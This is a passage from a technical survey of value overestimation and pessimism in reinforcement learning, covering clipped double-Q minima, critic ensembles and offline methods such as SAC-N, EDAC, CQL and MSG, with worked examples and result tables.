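FastTD3, a humanoid-control agent trained without layer normalisation, is the main contrast to BRO because it generally did better with the minimum. Seo and colleagues tried adding layer normalisation and shortcut connections between layers, but these tended to slow training without significant gains. They suggest that FastTD3 is stable without them because it learns from up to thousands of simulated robots at once, in batches of 32,768 steps, so its data are varied and close to what the current policy does.

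If that is right, varied data can replace layer normalisation in keeping training stable, but it can't replace the minimum. The evidence is only three runs per task, and Seo and colleagues don't report whether the minimum still helped after they added layer normalisation.

Two other studies from 2025 found that the clipped minimum still helps when critics predict a distribution of returns. In *D2 Actor Critic*, removing the minimum clearly lowered scores on three locomotion tasks, as did replacing the distribution with a single number, and removing both lowered them most. *ADDQ* compared ways to build the target in a version of SAC that predicts distributions. On a set of simulated robot tasks, the clipped minimum did far better than a single critic or double Q-learning.

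### Search brings overestimation back

A stronger search for high values can make an agent need the minimum again. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added a search to MR.Q, an agent that takes the minimum of two critics. MR.Q learns a dynamics model to improve its internal description of states but doesn't use the model to plan.

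1. The agent proposes many sequences of three actions, some random and some from its actor.
2. It predicts the outcome of each sequence with the dynamics model, then adds the predicted rewards to the critics' value of the final state.
3. It proposes new sequences close to the best ones and repeats the process.
4. It takes the first action of the sequence it finally selects, then searches again at the next step.

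The search made MR.Q worse on 16 of 17 tasks and caused overestimation on nearly all of them, although MR.Q's dynamics model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, which benefits from the same search. Chang and colleagues trace the problem to a data mismatch, in which the search chooses the agent's actions but the critics' targets still use the actor's, because searching for every target would take too much computation. The critics therefore have to value actions that the agent seldom tries, so real experience doesn't correct those values.

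Their solution, MRS.Q, takes the minimum of ten critics, both in the targets and during the search. On Gym, the benchmark that includes Hopper and Ant, MR.Q scored 1.46 times as high as TD3. Adding the search to MR.Q reduced this ratio to 0.67, and MRS.Q raised it to 1.54. The next table shows how changes to MRS.Q affected its score on each benchmark, including HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Scores are averaged over five runs per task.

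| Version of MRS.Q | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version (score) | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Two critics | −0.63 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| Five critics | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| Twenty critics | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Lower of a random pair, from ten | −0.49 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Average of the critics during search | −0.33 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.19 |

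Two critics were too few once the agent searched, and the gains from adding more levelled off at about ten. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which an agent that searches more thoroughly needs more critics in the minimum. In REDQ and Maxmin, by contrast, taking the minimum over many critics made values too low for the agent to learn well on Ant.

### What current agents do

The table lists how recent agents combine their critics in the target, and what happened when researchers changed the rule.

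| Agent | Source | Value used in the target | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRO (2024) | Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues | Average | Minimum did much worse |
| TD-MPC2 (2024) | Chang and colleagues | Lower of a random pair, from five | Minimum of ten did slightly better |
| FastTD3 (2025) | Seo and colleagues | Usually the minimum of two | Average generally did worse |
| D2AC (2025) | *D2 Actor Critic* | Minimum of two | No minimum did clearly worse |
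| MR.Q (2025) | Chang and colleagues | Minimum of two | Too few critics once the agent searches |
| MRS.Q (2026) | Chang and colleagues | Minimum of ten | Two critics did much worse, except on DeepMind Control |
| FastDSAC (2026) | Xue and colleagues | Minimum of two | Not part of the main ablations |

*FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines both remedies in an algorithm for humanoid robots. The algorithm always takes the minimum of two critics, but uses layer normalisation only on HumanoidBench, where the robot has 61 action dimensions. Xue and colleagues consider the minimum alone often insufficient in action spaces that large, because the critics have to value many actions unlike any in the data. On tasks with fewer than 30 action dimensions, they found the algorithm stable without normalisation.

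The agent in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) draws two critics at random from five, as REDQ does from ten. With only two critics, it did about as well on most tasks and slightly worse on two hard ones, Dog Run and Humanoid Walk.

Other recent agents rely mainly on network design, and their experiments don't show whether they need the minimum. SimbaV2 averaged 0.892 on 57 tasks, against 0.780 for the best earlier agent with a similar number of updates. Its performance kept improving as updates per step rose to eight, without an ensemble or resets. Lee and colleagues tested 13 changes to its design, but none to how the critics are combined. Kim and colleagues built FlashSAC on SAC and added constraints to the critic's network one at a time. Each made training more stable, but the main ablations didn't vary how the critics are combined. *XQC* (2025) also constrains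 the critic's features and weights, and *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) found layer normalisation critical, especially on complex tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

### Where the minimum still helps

Most of these results make sense if the minimum mainly compensates for critics that extrapolate badly. It helps plain critics like those of TD3, SAC and FastTD3. Layer normalisation removes much of this error, so there is less to correct, but the minimum still lowers the estimates.

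In the earlier calculation of the error in the highest score, the lower of two critics' scores was too high when the agent chose among ten actions, but too low when it had only one. A normalised critic probably has fewer false peaks for the actor to find, which would bring it closer to the one-action case, where taking the minimum does harm. No experiment here tested this explanation directly.

Normalisation doesn't always make the minimum unnecessary. MRS.Q and TD-MPC2 both normalise their state representations, and both did better with the minimum of ten critics than with the minimum of two chosen at random. These agents search harder for high-value actions than an ordinary actor does, and MRS.Q's search also leaves its critics with less relevant data.

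Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of tasks. In the MRS.Q experiments, the larger minimum mattered most on Gym and on HumanoidBench with hands, and hardly at all on DeepMind Control. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because DeepMind Control tasks give smoother rewards and don't end early when the robot fails. Furuta and colleagues similarly found in 2021 that two critics helped SAC only on tasks that end early. Half the tasks in the 64-design study came from DeepMind Control, as did some of BRO's, so both studies may understate the value of the minimum on robots that can fall and lose all later reward. Testing the minimum with and without layer normalisation on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant would help separate the network's effect from the task's.

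## What does pessimism achieve when the data are fixed?

An agent that learns by acting can correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of human driving. It can't test its estimates as it learns, so errors persist unless it avoids them from the start. Pessimism therefore matters more in this setting than online, and its theoretical justification is also clearest here.

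### Actions missing from the dataset

An offline critic's target, like an online one's, includes a value for the action that the actor would take next. If the dataset contains no similar action in a similar state, no recorded reward constrains that value, and the actor moves towards unseen actions that the critic overrates. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) calls new experience a "safety valve" that offline learning removes.

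*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) measured how poorly SAC performs when the data are fixed. It used 18 HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot data, and scaled scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. SAC, using the usual minimum over two critics, averaged 16.2, while a policy that copied the recorded actions averaged 49.9.

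SAC did worst on some of the best data. On recordings of an expert on Hopper, it scored 0.7, while copying the recorded actions scored 107.7. An expert rarely acts badly, so its recordings give the critic little evidence that other actions are worse. SAC's best score was 86.8, against 62.9 for copying. It came on HalfCheetah data that an agent collected while training to expert level, which include many kinds of action.

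Neural networks and bootstrapping make overestimation worse, but *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows that it arises without either. In the paper's example, an agent estimates each action's value by averaging its recorded rewards, then makes a single choice between the actions. The average of n noisy rewards has a standard error proportional to 1/√n, so the actions recorded least often have the least reliable estimates.

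Suppose one action is worth 1 and appears 100 times in the dataset, while nine others are worth 0 and appear once each. Every reward has noise with standard deviation 1. One of the nine worthless actions has the highest estimate about 79% of the time, and more data on the good action would hardly change this. If the agent subtracts two standard errors from every estimate before choosing, it picks a worthless action about 2% of the time.

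### The guarantee in its simplest form

Let r(x) be the true value of option x, and let m(x) be a score that never exceeds it. Choose the option x with the highest score. Then for any rival option y,

r(x) ≥ m(x) ≥ m(y)

The left inequality holds because the score is never too high, and the right one because x has the highest score. Subtracting r(x) and m(y) from r(y) gives

r(y) − r(x) ≤ r(y) − m(y)

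The left side is what the agent loses by choosing x instead of y. If y is the best option, this loss is at most the amount by which y's score falls below its true value.

The score must therefore not be too high for any option, because a search for the highest score tends to find the options that are overestimated. It must also be nearly right for a good option, but it can be too low by any amount for bad ones. If the score is too high by e at the chosen option, the bound on the loss grows by e.

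An agent can build such a score from an estimate and a margin of error. Suppose each option's estimate is within Γ(x) of its true value, and let m(x) be the estimate minus Γ(x). This score never exceeds the true value and falls short of it by at most 2Γ(x), so an agent that picks the highest score loses at most 2Γ at the best option. An agent that picks the highest estimate can lose up to Γ at the best option plus Γ at the option it picked. The table shows how much the second term can matter.

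| Option | Estimate | Margin Γ | Estimate − Γ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| B | 7.6 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| C | 11.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| D | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate chooses C, the worst one. A pessimistic agent picks the option with the highest low score, which is B, worth 8. It misses D, the best option, worth 9, because the data on D are poor. Its loss of 1 is well within the guaranteed limit of 5, which is D's value minus its low score of 4.

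Optimism gives a different guarantee. If no score is too low, the loss is at most the amount by which the chosen option's score is too high. This suits an agent that can try the option and correct its score, which an offline agent can't do. Jin and colleagues note that their penalty is the bonus online agents use for exploration, with its sign reversed.

### Decisions over many steps

Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration algorithm extends this reasoning to sequences of decisions. It works backwards from the last step of a task with H steps, each giving a reward between 0 and 1.

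1. It sets the value of everything after the last step to 0.
2. For each state and action at the current step, it uses the dataset to estimate the reward plus the value of the next state.
3. It subtracts a penalty Γ that is at least as large as the error in that estimate.
4. It raises any negative result to 0 and caps the rest at the number of steps left, since no return can lie outside that range.
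5. In each state it picks the action with the highest result, which becomes the state's value in the calculation for the step before.

The theorem requires the penalties to cover the errors for all states, actions and steps at once, with high probability. No estimated value then exceeds what the learned policy would really obtain, and the single-choice argument applies at every step. The gaps add up to

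loss ≤ 2 × (Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γ_H)

where each Γ is the average penalty on the states and actions that the best policy would visit at that step. In a ten-step task with a penalty of 0.05 at each of those steps, the loss is at most 1 out of a possible 10. Penalties elsewhere don't enter the sum, however large they are. But if the best policy has to pass through a state that the dataset lacks, the penalty there can be as large as all the reward still to come, and the guarantee becomes worthless.

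*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) applies pessimism to problems small enough to store in a table. Its penalty is proportional to H/√n, where H is the length of the task and n is the number of times the dataset records the action in that state. An action with 100 records gets a tenth of the penalty of an action with one. For larger problems, Jin and colleagues assume a linear Markov decision process, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. If the dataset covers the best policy's path well, the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded attempts, so four times as much data halves the bound. They also proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this by more than factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the task.

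Many earlier guarantees assumed all-policy coverage, meaning that the dataset covers everything any policy could reach. *A Tutorial* points out that almost every combination of position and move in Go can be reached by some policy, so a dataset that met this condition would be enormous. With pessimism, the data only have to cover the states and actions that a single good policy reaches.

Good coverage isn't enough without conditions on the critic. *A Tutorial* describes a case where the critic can represent every policy's values exactly and the data vary in every direction of the feature space. Supervised learning would work under these conditions, but offline reinforcement learning can still need an impractical amount of data because errors in bootstrapped targets compound over steps. The linear assumption rules out such cases. Neural-network critics don't satisfy it, and nothing guarantees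 that an ensemble's disagreement is as large as its error.

### SAC-N and the size of the minimum

An and colleagues nevertheless tried using disagreement among the critics as the penalty, in its simplest form. Their SAC-N takes the minimum over all N critics, both in the targets and in the actor's update. For independent normal errors, the minimum falls further below the mean on average as N grows, but by less with each added critic. The table gives this distance in standard deviations (σ).

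| Critics in the minimum | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of σ below the mean | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 3.04 |

Going from 10 critics to 500 only doubles the penalty. The penalty falls mainly on unfamiliar actions, because training pulls all the critics towards the same value on recorded ones. An and colleagues checked this on HalfCheetah by measuring how far the minimum of ten critics lay below their mean. This gap was much larger for random actions than for recorded ones, and the difference grew with the number of critics. Random actions are an easy test, though, because most of them lie far from the data, and an actor can also exploit errors close to it.

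The next table compares SAC-N with other methods, with results averaged over four runs. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the strongest earlier method in the comparison, directly lowers the values of unseen actions. EDAC refines SAC-N. "Medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as the expert, and "medium-replay" data are the replay buffer from training that policy.

| Dataset | Copying | SAC | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
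|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 54.1 | 0.8 | 61.9 | 100.3 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, expert | 107.7 | 0.7 | 106.5 | 110.3 | 110.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 70.9 | −0.3 | 79.5 | 87.9 | 92.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 20.3 | −0.4 | 76.8 | 78.7 | 87.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 43.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 65.9 |
| Average of all 18 datasets | 49.9 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

Changing the number of critics in the minimum turned one of the worst methods into one of the best. On Hopper's medium data, SAC-N learned an expert-level policy from recordings of a mediocre one. But it needed very different numbers of critics for different robots.

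| Robot | Critics in SAC-N | Critics in EDAC |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 10 |
| Walker2d | 20, or 100 on expert data | 10 |
| Hopper | 200 to 500 | 50 |

An and colleagues kept the settings behind the reported scores mostly constant for each robot. Five critics or fewer were enough on replay data, which contain varied actions. Training with 500 critics on Hopper took twice as long as SAC and used about four times as much memory. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SAC-N as often needing a large ensemble for stable results.

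SAC-N also failed on some small datasets. On a task where a simulated hand has to align a pen, with only 5,000 recorded steps of human demonstration, SAC-N scored 9.5, EDAC scored 52.1, and simply copying the demonstrations scored 25.8. SAC-N's results on Hopper may also be hard to reproduce. Upadhyay lists scores from published benchmark reports, where SAC-N gets 40.8 on the medium data instead of the original 100.3, while EDAC gets 101.7, almost exactly its original score.

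### Why EDAC needs fewer critics

The critics in an ensemble can agree in some directions and disagree in others, and the actor can still move in the directions where they agree. Suppose actions have two dimensions and two critics both value a recorded action at 10. Along the first dimension, both estimates rise by 0.8 per unit. Along the second, Critic 1's estimate rises by 0.6 per unit and Critic 2's falls by 0.6.

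| Unseen action | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit along the first dimension | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| One unit along the second dimension | 10.6 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

The minimum discourages the second move but not the first, although the dataset contains neither action. An and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the critics' gradients are well aligned. Let 1 − ε be the lowest cosine similarity between any two gradients, which is 1 when they all point the same way, and let d be the number of action dimensions. There is then a direction in which the variance of the N critics' estimates, at distance k from a recorded action, is at most

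k² · ε · (N − 1) / (N · d)

The proof assumes that the critics agree on the recorded action, that their gradients there have length 1, and that their estimates are linear near it. If the gradients are nearly aligned, there is a direction away from the recorded action in which the ensemble applies almost no penalty, however many critics it has. On Hopper's medium dataset, SAC-N also scored much worse when its critics' gradients were aligned.

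Ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC) therefore adds a term to the critics' training that penalises similar gradients at recorded actions. In the two-dimensional example, if three critics' gradients pointed 120 degrees apart, any step away from the recorded action would lower at least one critic's estimate by at least half a unit per unit of distance, so the minimum would fall too.

An and colleagues varied the weight of this term on Hopper with 50 critics throughout, which isolates its effect from that of ensemble size.

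| Hopper data | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| Expert | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |
| Medium-replay | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
| Random | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

The method failed on the medium and expert data without the term and reached expert-level scores with it. The term wasn't needed on the replay data, and it hurt performance on data from a random policy. Too much of it hurt performance on three of the four datasets.

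Forcing the critics' values apart, instead of their gradients, didn't work. On Walker2d's expert data, the values either exploded or came out far too low, and the best of three attempts earned a return of 511 against EDAC's 5,236. The method made the critics disagree about recorded actions as well as unseen ones. A useful penalty has to distinguish between recorded and unseen actions, as EDAC's does by leaving the critics in close agreement on the data. Even so, all the critics train towards one shared target, which can distort what their disagreement means.

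### Lowering unseen values directly

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes a more direct approach and needs no large ensemble. It adds a term to the critic's training loss:

α × (average value of actions the policy favours − average value of recorded actions)

If the critic assigns a value of 8 to a favoured but unseen action and 5 to a recorded one, the penalty is α times the difference, or 3α. Training reduces this penalty by lowering the 8 and raising the 5, until the added error against the Bellman target outweighs the reduction. The aim is a value estimate below the true value, and α sets how pessimistic the estimate is.

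CQL lowers the values of unseen actions whether or not the critic's estimates are accurate. SAC-N penalises an unseen action only if its critics disagree about its value, so it can choose one to which they all give similar values. An and colleagues found that SAC-N and EDAC chose a wider range of actions than CQL. This probably explains part of their advantage on data from mediocre policies, where a good agent has to depart from the recorded behaviour. CQL didn't benefit from a larger ensemble, and its score on Hopper's medium data fell from 61.9 with two critics to 43.7 with 100.

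More recent work tries to make CQL-style estimates less pessimistic. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) builds targets from several recorded steps instead of one, which moves the learned values closer to those of the policy that collected the data. Kim and Oh prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the data-collecting policy, and report that their method consistently beat single-step methods on D4RL.

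### The amount of pessimism and its structure

The simple guarantee can be made tighter in a way that shows why the amount of pessimism is a poor measure of its cost. Let g(x) = r(x) − m(x) be the amount by which the score underrates option x. If x has the highest score, then for any rival y,

r(y) − r(x) = [m(y) − m(x)] + [g(y) − g(x)] ≤ g(y) − g(x)

The loss depends on how much more the score underestimates the best option than the chosen one. As with overestimation, an error that is the same for every option causes no loss. If the score underestimates the best option by 1 and the others by 0, the loss can be as large as 1.

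Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, prove a stronger claim for agents that must act in environments they didn't train in. Their example is a two-jointed robot arm that must bring its hand to the centre of a circle. The agent trains with the shoulder at four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart, and is tested with the shoulder anywhere on the circle. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change the value of any action, so a good agent should learn values that don't change with rotation.

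Weltevrede and colleagues train a network to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values. They prove that if those values respect the symmetry, and the gap between the best action's value and the rest is wide enough, the network's policy is optimal in the new environments with high probability. This holds however far the values fall below the true ones. They also construct cases in which mildly pessimistic values that break the symmetry lead to a poor policy, while far more pessimistic values that respect it lead to an optimal one.

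The results of an experiment on the robot arm, with 50 runs per setting, were consistent with the theorems. With symmetric values, performance in new positions stayed close to optimal even when the underestimate was ten times the largest possible return, but with asymmetric values, performance fell as pessimism grew.

The proofs assume infinitely wide networks, an exact symmetry and values that already give the best policy in the training environments, so they don't address how to learn such values from poor data. They are relevant to offline learning because a method that penalises unfamiliar actions bases its penalties on the dataset, and these penalties will break the symmetry if the dataset covers one position of the arm better than another. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore also trained the policy to act consistently across rotated copies of the same state. With CQL and another standard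 offline method, this improved generalisation more than adding rotated copies to the dataset did.

### Tuning the coefficient in 2026

Some current offline methods still penalize value estimates by subtracting a multiple of an ensemble's spread. *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) trains ten critics and applies this penalty in the target. The policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action over several steps. The method averaged about 96 on nine D4RL robot datasets, against about 78 for CQL.

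*Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (Sochopoulos, Whitammer et al., 2026) also penalises the spread of ten critics' value estimates in offline training, but sets the pessimism coefficient by task and sometimes switches the penalty off.

| Training | Critics | Pessimism coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Offline: puzzles, scenes, cubes and mazes with a four-legged robot | 10 | 0.5 |
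| Offline: mazes with a humanoid robot | 10 | 0 |
| Online, in simulation | 2 | 0 |
| On a real robot arm | 2 | 0 |

Without any penalty, the method succeeded in 82% of attempts on the medium humanoid mazes, close to the best result in the comparison. Sochopoulos and colleagues took the offline settings from earlier work and don't explain why the penalty coefficient is zero for these mazes. Task length doesn't seem to fully explain the choice. A penalty has more steps to accumulate in longer tasks, but the largest maze for the four-legged robot has the same discount factor as the humanoid mazes and keeps the coefficient of 0.5.

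The way these policies are trained probably reduces the need for a pessimistic critic. Sochopoulos and colleagues train theirs to reproduce actions from the data, giving more weight to those the critic rates highly, so the policy tends to stay close to the data. Selim and colleagues also include an imitation term, and found that performance fell when the critic's influence was too strong relative to that term. On the real robot, new experience provides a further check. Training there alternated with rounds of ten new attempts, and average success on three tasks rose from 36% to 86%.

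Upadhyay tested the coefficient in an agent built on implicit Q-learning, which avoids the problem of unseen actions by learning only from the values of recorded ones. On Walker2d's medium data, the agent scored 77.4 with a coefficient of 1 and 82.5 with a coefficient of 0. On Hopper's medium-replay data, it scored 13.7 and 58.1. Upadhyay concludes that no single coefficient is best everywhere, but 0 did better than 1 on both of these datasets. The evidence for tuning the coefficient by task is a small difference in average score over four datasets, 59.4 against 57.7, from a single run of each version. The full method scored 59.3 on Hopper's medium-replay data in this test and 101.6 in the paper's main comparison, so a difference of 1.7 could easily be noise.

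The pessimism coefficient is also hard to tune in offline learning. Comparing coefficients by the scores of the resulting policies requires running them in the environment, which a hospital or car maker may be unable to do safely. Upadhyay instead chose the coefficient using a held-out part of the dataset. This avoids new interaction, but the held-out data have the same gaps as the training data, so they can't show how a policy would perform on actions that nobody recorded.

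## How can a pessimistic ensemble become optimistic?

In offline reinforcement learning, an ensemble makes its value estimates pessimistic by lowering them where its critics disagree. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed in *Why So Pessimistic?* that the usual way of training the ensemble can turn this penalty into a bonus. The problem comes from training every critic towards the same pessimistic target, as TD3, REDQ, SAC-N and EDAC do.

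### Two places to apply pessimism

Suppose three critics value the next action at 6, 10 and 14, the reward is 0 and there is no discounting. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 3.3. With a shared target, the ensemble combines the estimates first, for instance as the mean minus one standard deviation, and all three critics learn the result, 6.7:

y = r + γ · (mean of Q(s′, a′) − standard deviation of Q(s′, a′))

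With independent targets, critic i learns only from its own estimate:

yᵢ = r + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a′)

The critics then learn values of 6, 10 and 14, so their disagreement about the next action carries over to the current one. Only the actor's training is pessimistic, because the actor maximises the critics' mean minus a multiple of their spread.

### How the penalty changes sign

Ghasemipour and colleagues compared the two designs for a fixed policy and infinitely wide networks, whose behaviour during training has an exact formula. Each critic's estimates at the next states and actions in the dataset are

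Qᵢ = C·y + eᵢ

Here y lists the targets for all recorded steps. C is a table of weights that gives the effect of each target on each estimate, and it is the same for every critic. The leftover eᵢ comes from critic i's random starting weights. After many rounds of bootstrapping, the effects of later steps add up to M = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, and the pessimistic estimates, with r for the rewards and SD for the standard deviation across critics, approach

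- independent targets: M·C·r − SD(M·e)
- shared targets: M·C·r − M·SD(e)

M·C·r is the estimate without pessimism, and the rest is the penalty. With independent targets, each critic's leftover term is carried back through the steps before its spread is measured, so the penalty can't be negative. With shared targets, the spread is measured at each step and then carried back. If C contains negative weights, this penalty can be negative, and subtracting it raises the estimate.

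Negative weights are common when a model extrapolates. If a straight line passes through the targets at points 1 and 2, its value at point 3 is twice the target at 2 minus the target at 1. Lowering the target at point 1 therefore raises the estimate at point 3.

A small example shows the effect. Every reward is 0, so every true value is 0, and there is no discounting. The dataset has two steps. At the action that follows step 2, the critics' leftovers have a standard deviation of 4, and no target affects the estimate. At the action that follows step 1, the leftovers have a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate falls by 0.5 for each unit that step 2's target rises. With shared targets:

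1. The estimates after step 2 average 0, so the pessimistic value is −4, and every critic's target for step 2 becomes −4.
2. This target changes every estimate after step 1 by −0.5 × −4 = +2.
3. Those estimates now average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The pessimistic value is 1, for an action worth 0.

With independent targets, each critic passes on its own leftover, half as large and with the opposite sign. The estimates after step 1 still average 0. If the leftovers are unrelated, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²) = 2.24, so the pessimistic value is −2.24.

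Ghasemipour and colleagues tested how easily this happens by generating 1,000 random problems with linear critics, for which the same formulas hold. Each had five episodes of five steps, 30 state dimensions, 30 action dimensions and a discount factor of 0.5. They discarded the runs in which bootstrapping would diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs, or at least 22%, shared targets gave a bonus to at least one next state and action. A run counted even if only one of its 25 steps received a bonus, and the data were pure noise. The result therefore shows that the flaw is easy to produce, but it is weak evidence of how often it occurs in real tasks.

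Shared targets did well in another test. An agent moves right along a line towards a reward, and the dataset has no steps from the middle third of the line. An ensemble of 64 critics with independent targets disagreed most about states from which the agent would still have to cross the gap, as it should. Ensembles with shared targets gave a similar lower bound on the values.

Even with independent targets, the penalty guarantees only that the estimate is lower than the critics' mean. If that mean is too high by more than the penalty, the estimate is still too high.

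### MSG and the ant mazes

Ghasemipour and colleagues developed Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG), an offline method that uses independent targets. Its actor maximises the mean of the critics minus four or eight standard deviations. MSG can also add a CQL-style penalty on the values of unseen actions. They found this penalty necessary when the data came only from an expert, or when small deviations could substantially reduce performance, as on Hopper and Walker2d.

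MSG roughly matched the leading methods on D4RL's HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d data. Its largest gains came on D4RL's antmaze tasks, in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze from one corner to the opposite one. The robot is rewarded only at the goal, and the recorded runs follow arbitrary paths, so the agent has to combine parts of different runs. The table gives scores out of 100 for CQL, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and MSG.

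| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Small, diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |
| Average | 50.6 | 63.0 | 74.4 | 83.6 |

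Ghasemipour and colleagues took the CQL and IQL scores from earlier papers and chose MSG's settings separately for each maze, which favours MSG. The gap on the large mazes is probably too wide to come from tuning alone.

On RL Unplugged, a second offline benchmark, MSG matched or beat the leading methods on every simulated-body task except making a humanoid run, using networks with about a sixtieth as many parameters.

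Increasing the number of critics from 4 to 64 made no noticeable difference on the HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d data, but on the large mazes scores rose steadily from 1 critic to 4, 16 and 64. Small ensembles were also more sensitive to the other settings.

### Shared against independent targets

MSG and its shared-target versions differ by two lines of code, so comparing them isolates the effect of the targets. Both shared-target versions, one using the minimum and the other the mean minus the standard deviation, failed completely on the mazes with 4 critics and with 64. Later results were similar. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) reports no score above zero for SAC-N or EDAC on antmaze, and *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists both at zero on the medium and large mazes.

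Results on the HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d data are less clear. The shared mean minus standard deviation did worse there than a single critic. With four critics, the shared minimum matched MSG according to the main text of *Why So Pessimistic?*, but fell well short according to the appendix. With 64 critics, the shared minimum got much worse on 7 of the 12 datasets. An and colleagues had gotten good results on similar data with the same rule, but they chose the number of critics separately for each robot.

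These experiments show that the choice of target matters, but not that optimism caused the failures. *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) gives the opposite explanation, that shared targets are too pessimistic on antmaze and keep the agent from trying actions outside the data. It uses shared targets on the simpler robot tasks and independent ones on the mazes.

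The theorem allows for both explanations. If C has no negative weights, the shared penalty is at least as large as the independent one, because standard deviations add up in full while unrelated errors partly cancel. Suppose every step adds an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 1, each estimate depends only on the next step's target with a weight of 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. Over a long task, the shared penalty grows to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and the independent penalty to √(1/(1 − 0.99²)), or about 7.1. In a maze with a single distant reward, a penalty of 100 would hide the path to the goal. No measurement of the penalty's sign on antmaze settles which error hurt performance.

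### What the critics share

A pessimistic ensemble penalizes disagreement between its critics, so an error that all of them share passes into the target and the policy without a penalty. Independent targets remove one source of shared error, but three others remain.

- All critics learn from the same data. In *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), narrow recordings from an expert on Hopper made the whole ensemble overconfident about actions outside them. Ghasemipour and colleagues similarly found that critics can't predict how bad a poor action is if the data contain none.
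- All critics have the same architecture, so they tend to extrapolate alike. In the theorem they share the whole table C, and only their random starting weights differ.
- All critics receive the same reward signal. The rewards r appear in both formulas only in the part without pessimism. If every recorded reward were wrong, the estimates would change and the penalty would stay exactly the same. The same limit applies to errors that several reward proxies have in common.

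The ensemble's spread measures how much critics differ when the same procedure trains them on the same dataset from different starting weights. Ghasemipour and colleagues say the ensemble doesn't measure uncertainty about the environment.

Disagreement can also shrink during training. Werge and colleagues tracked it in online agents and found that it generally fell, especially relative to the growing values. Some decline is expected in an accurate ensemble as data accumulate, but a shared target would pull the critics together even if the target were wrong.

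### Cheaper ensembles

With 64 separate critics, MSG trained at 11% of the speed of a single critic. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tried three designs that need less computation and work well in supervised learning, where networks learn from fixed answers instead of their own estimates.

| Design | What the members share | Training speed with 64 members, relative to one critic |
|---|---|---|
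| Separate networks | No weights | 0.11 |
| Multi-head | All layers except the last | 0.88 |
| Multi-input multi-output | All layers except the first and last | 0.61 |
| Batch ensemble | The main weights of every layer, which each member rescales | 0.29 |

Of the three designs that need less computation, batch ensembles performed best on the HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d data. On the mazes, all three were unreliable and failed with most settings. This fits the shared-error explanation, since members that share layers can differ less, but the experiment didn't measure how much their errors overlapped. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another ensemble with shared weights to reduce computation.

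### Where shared targets work

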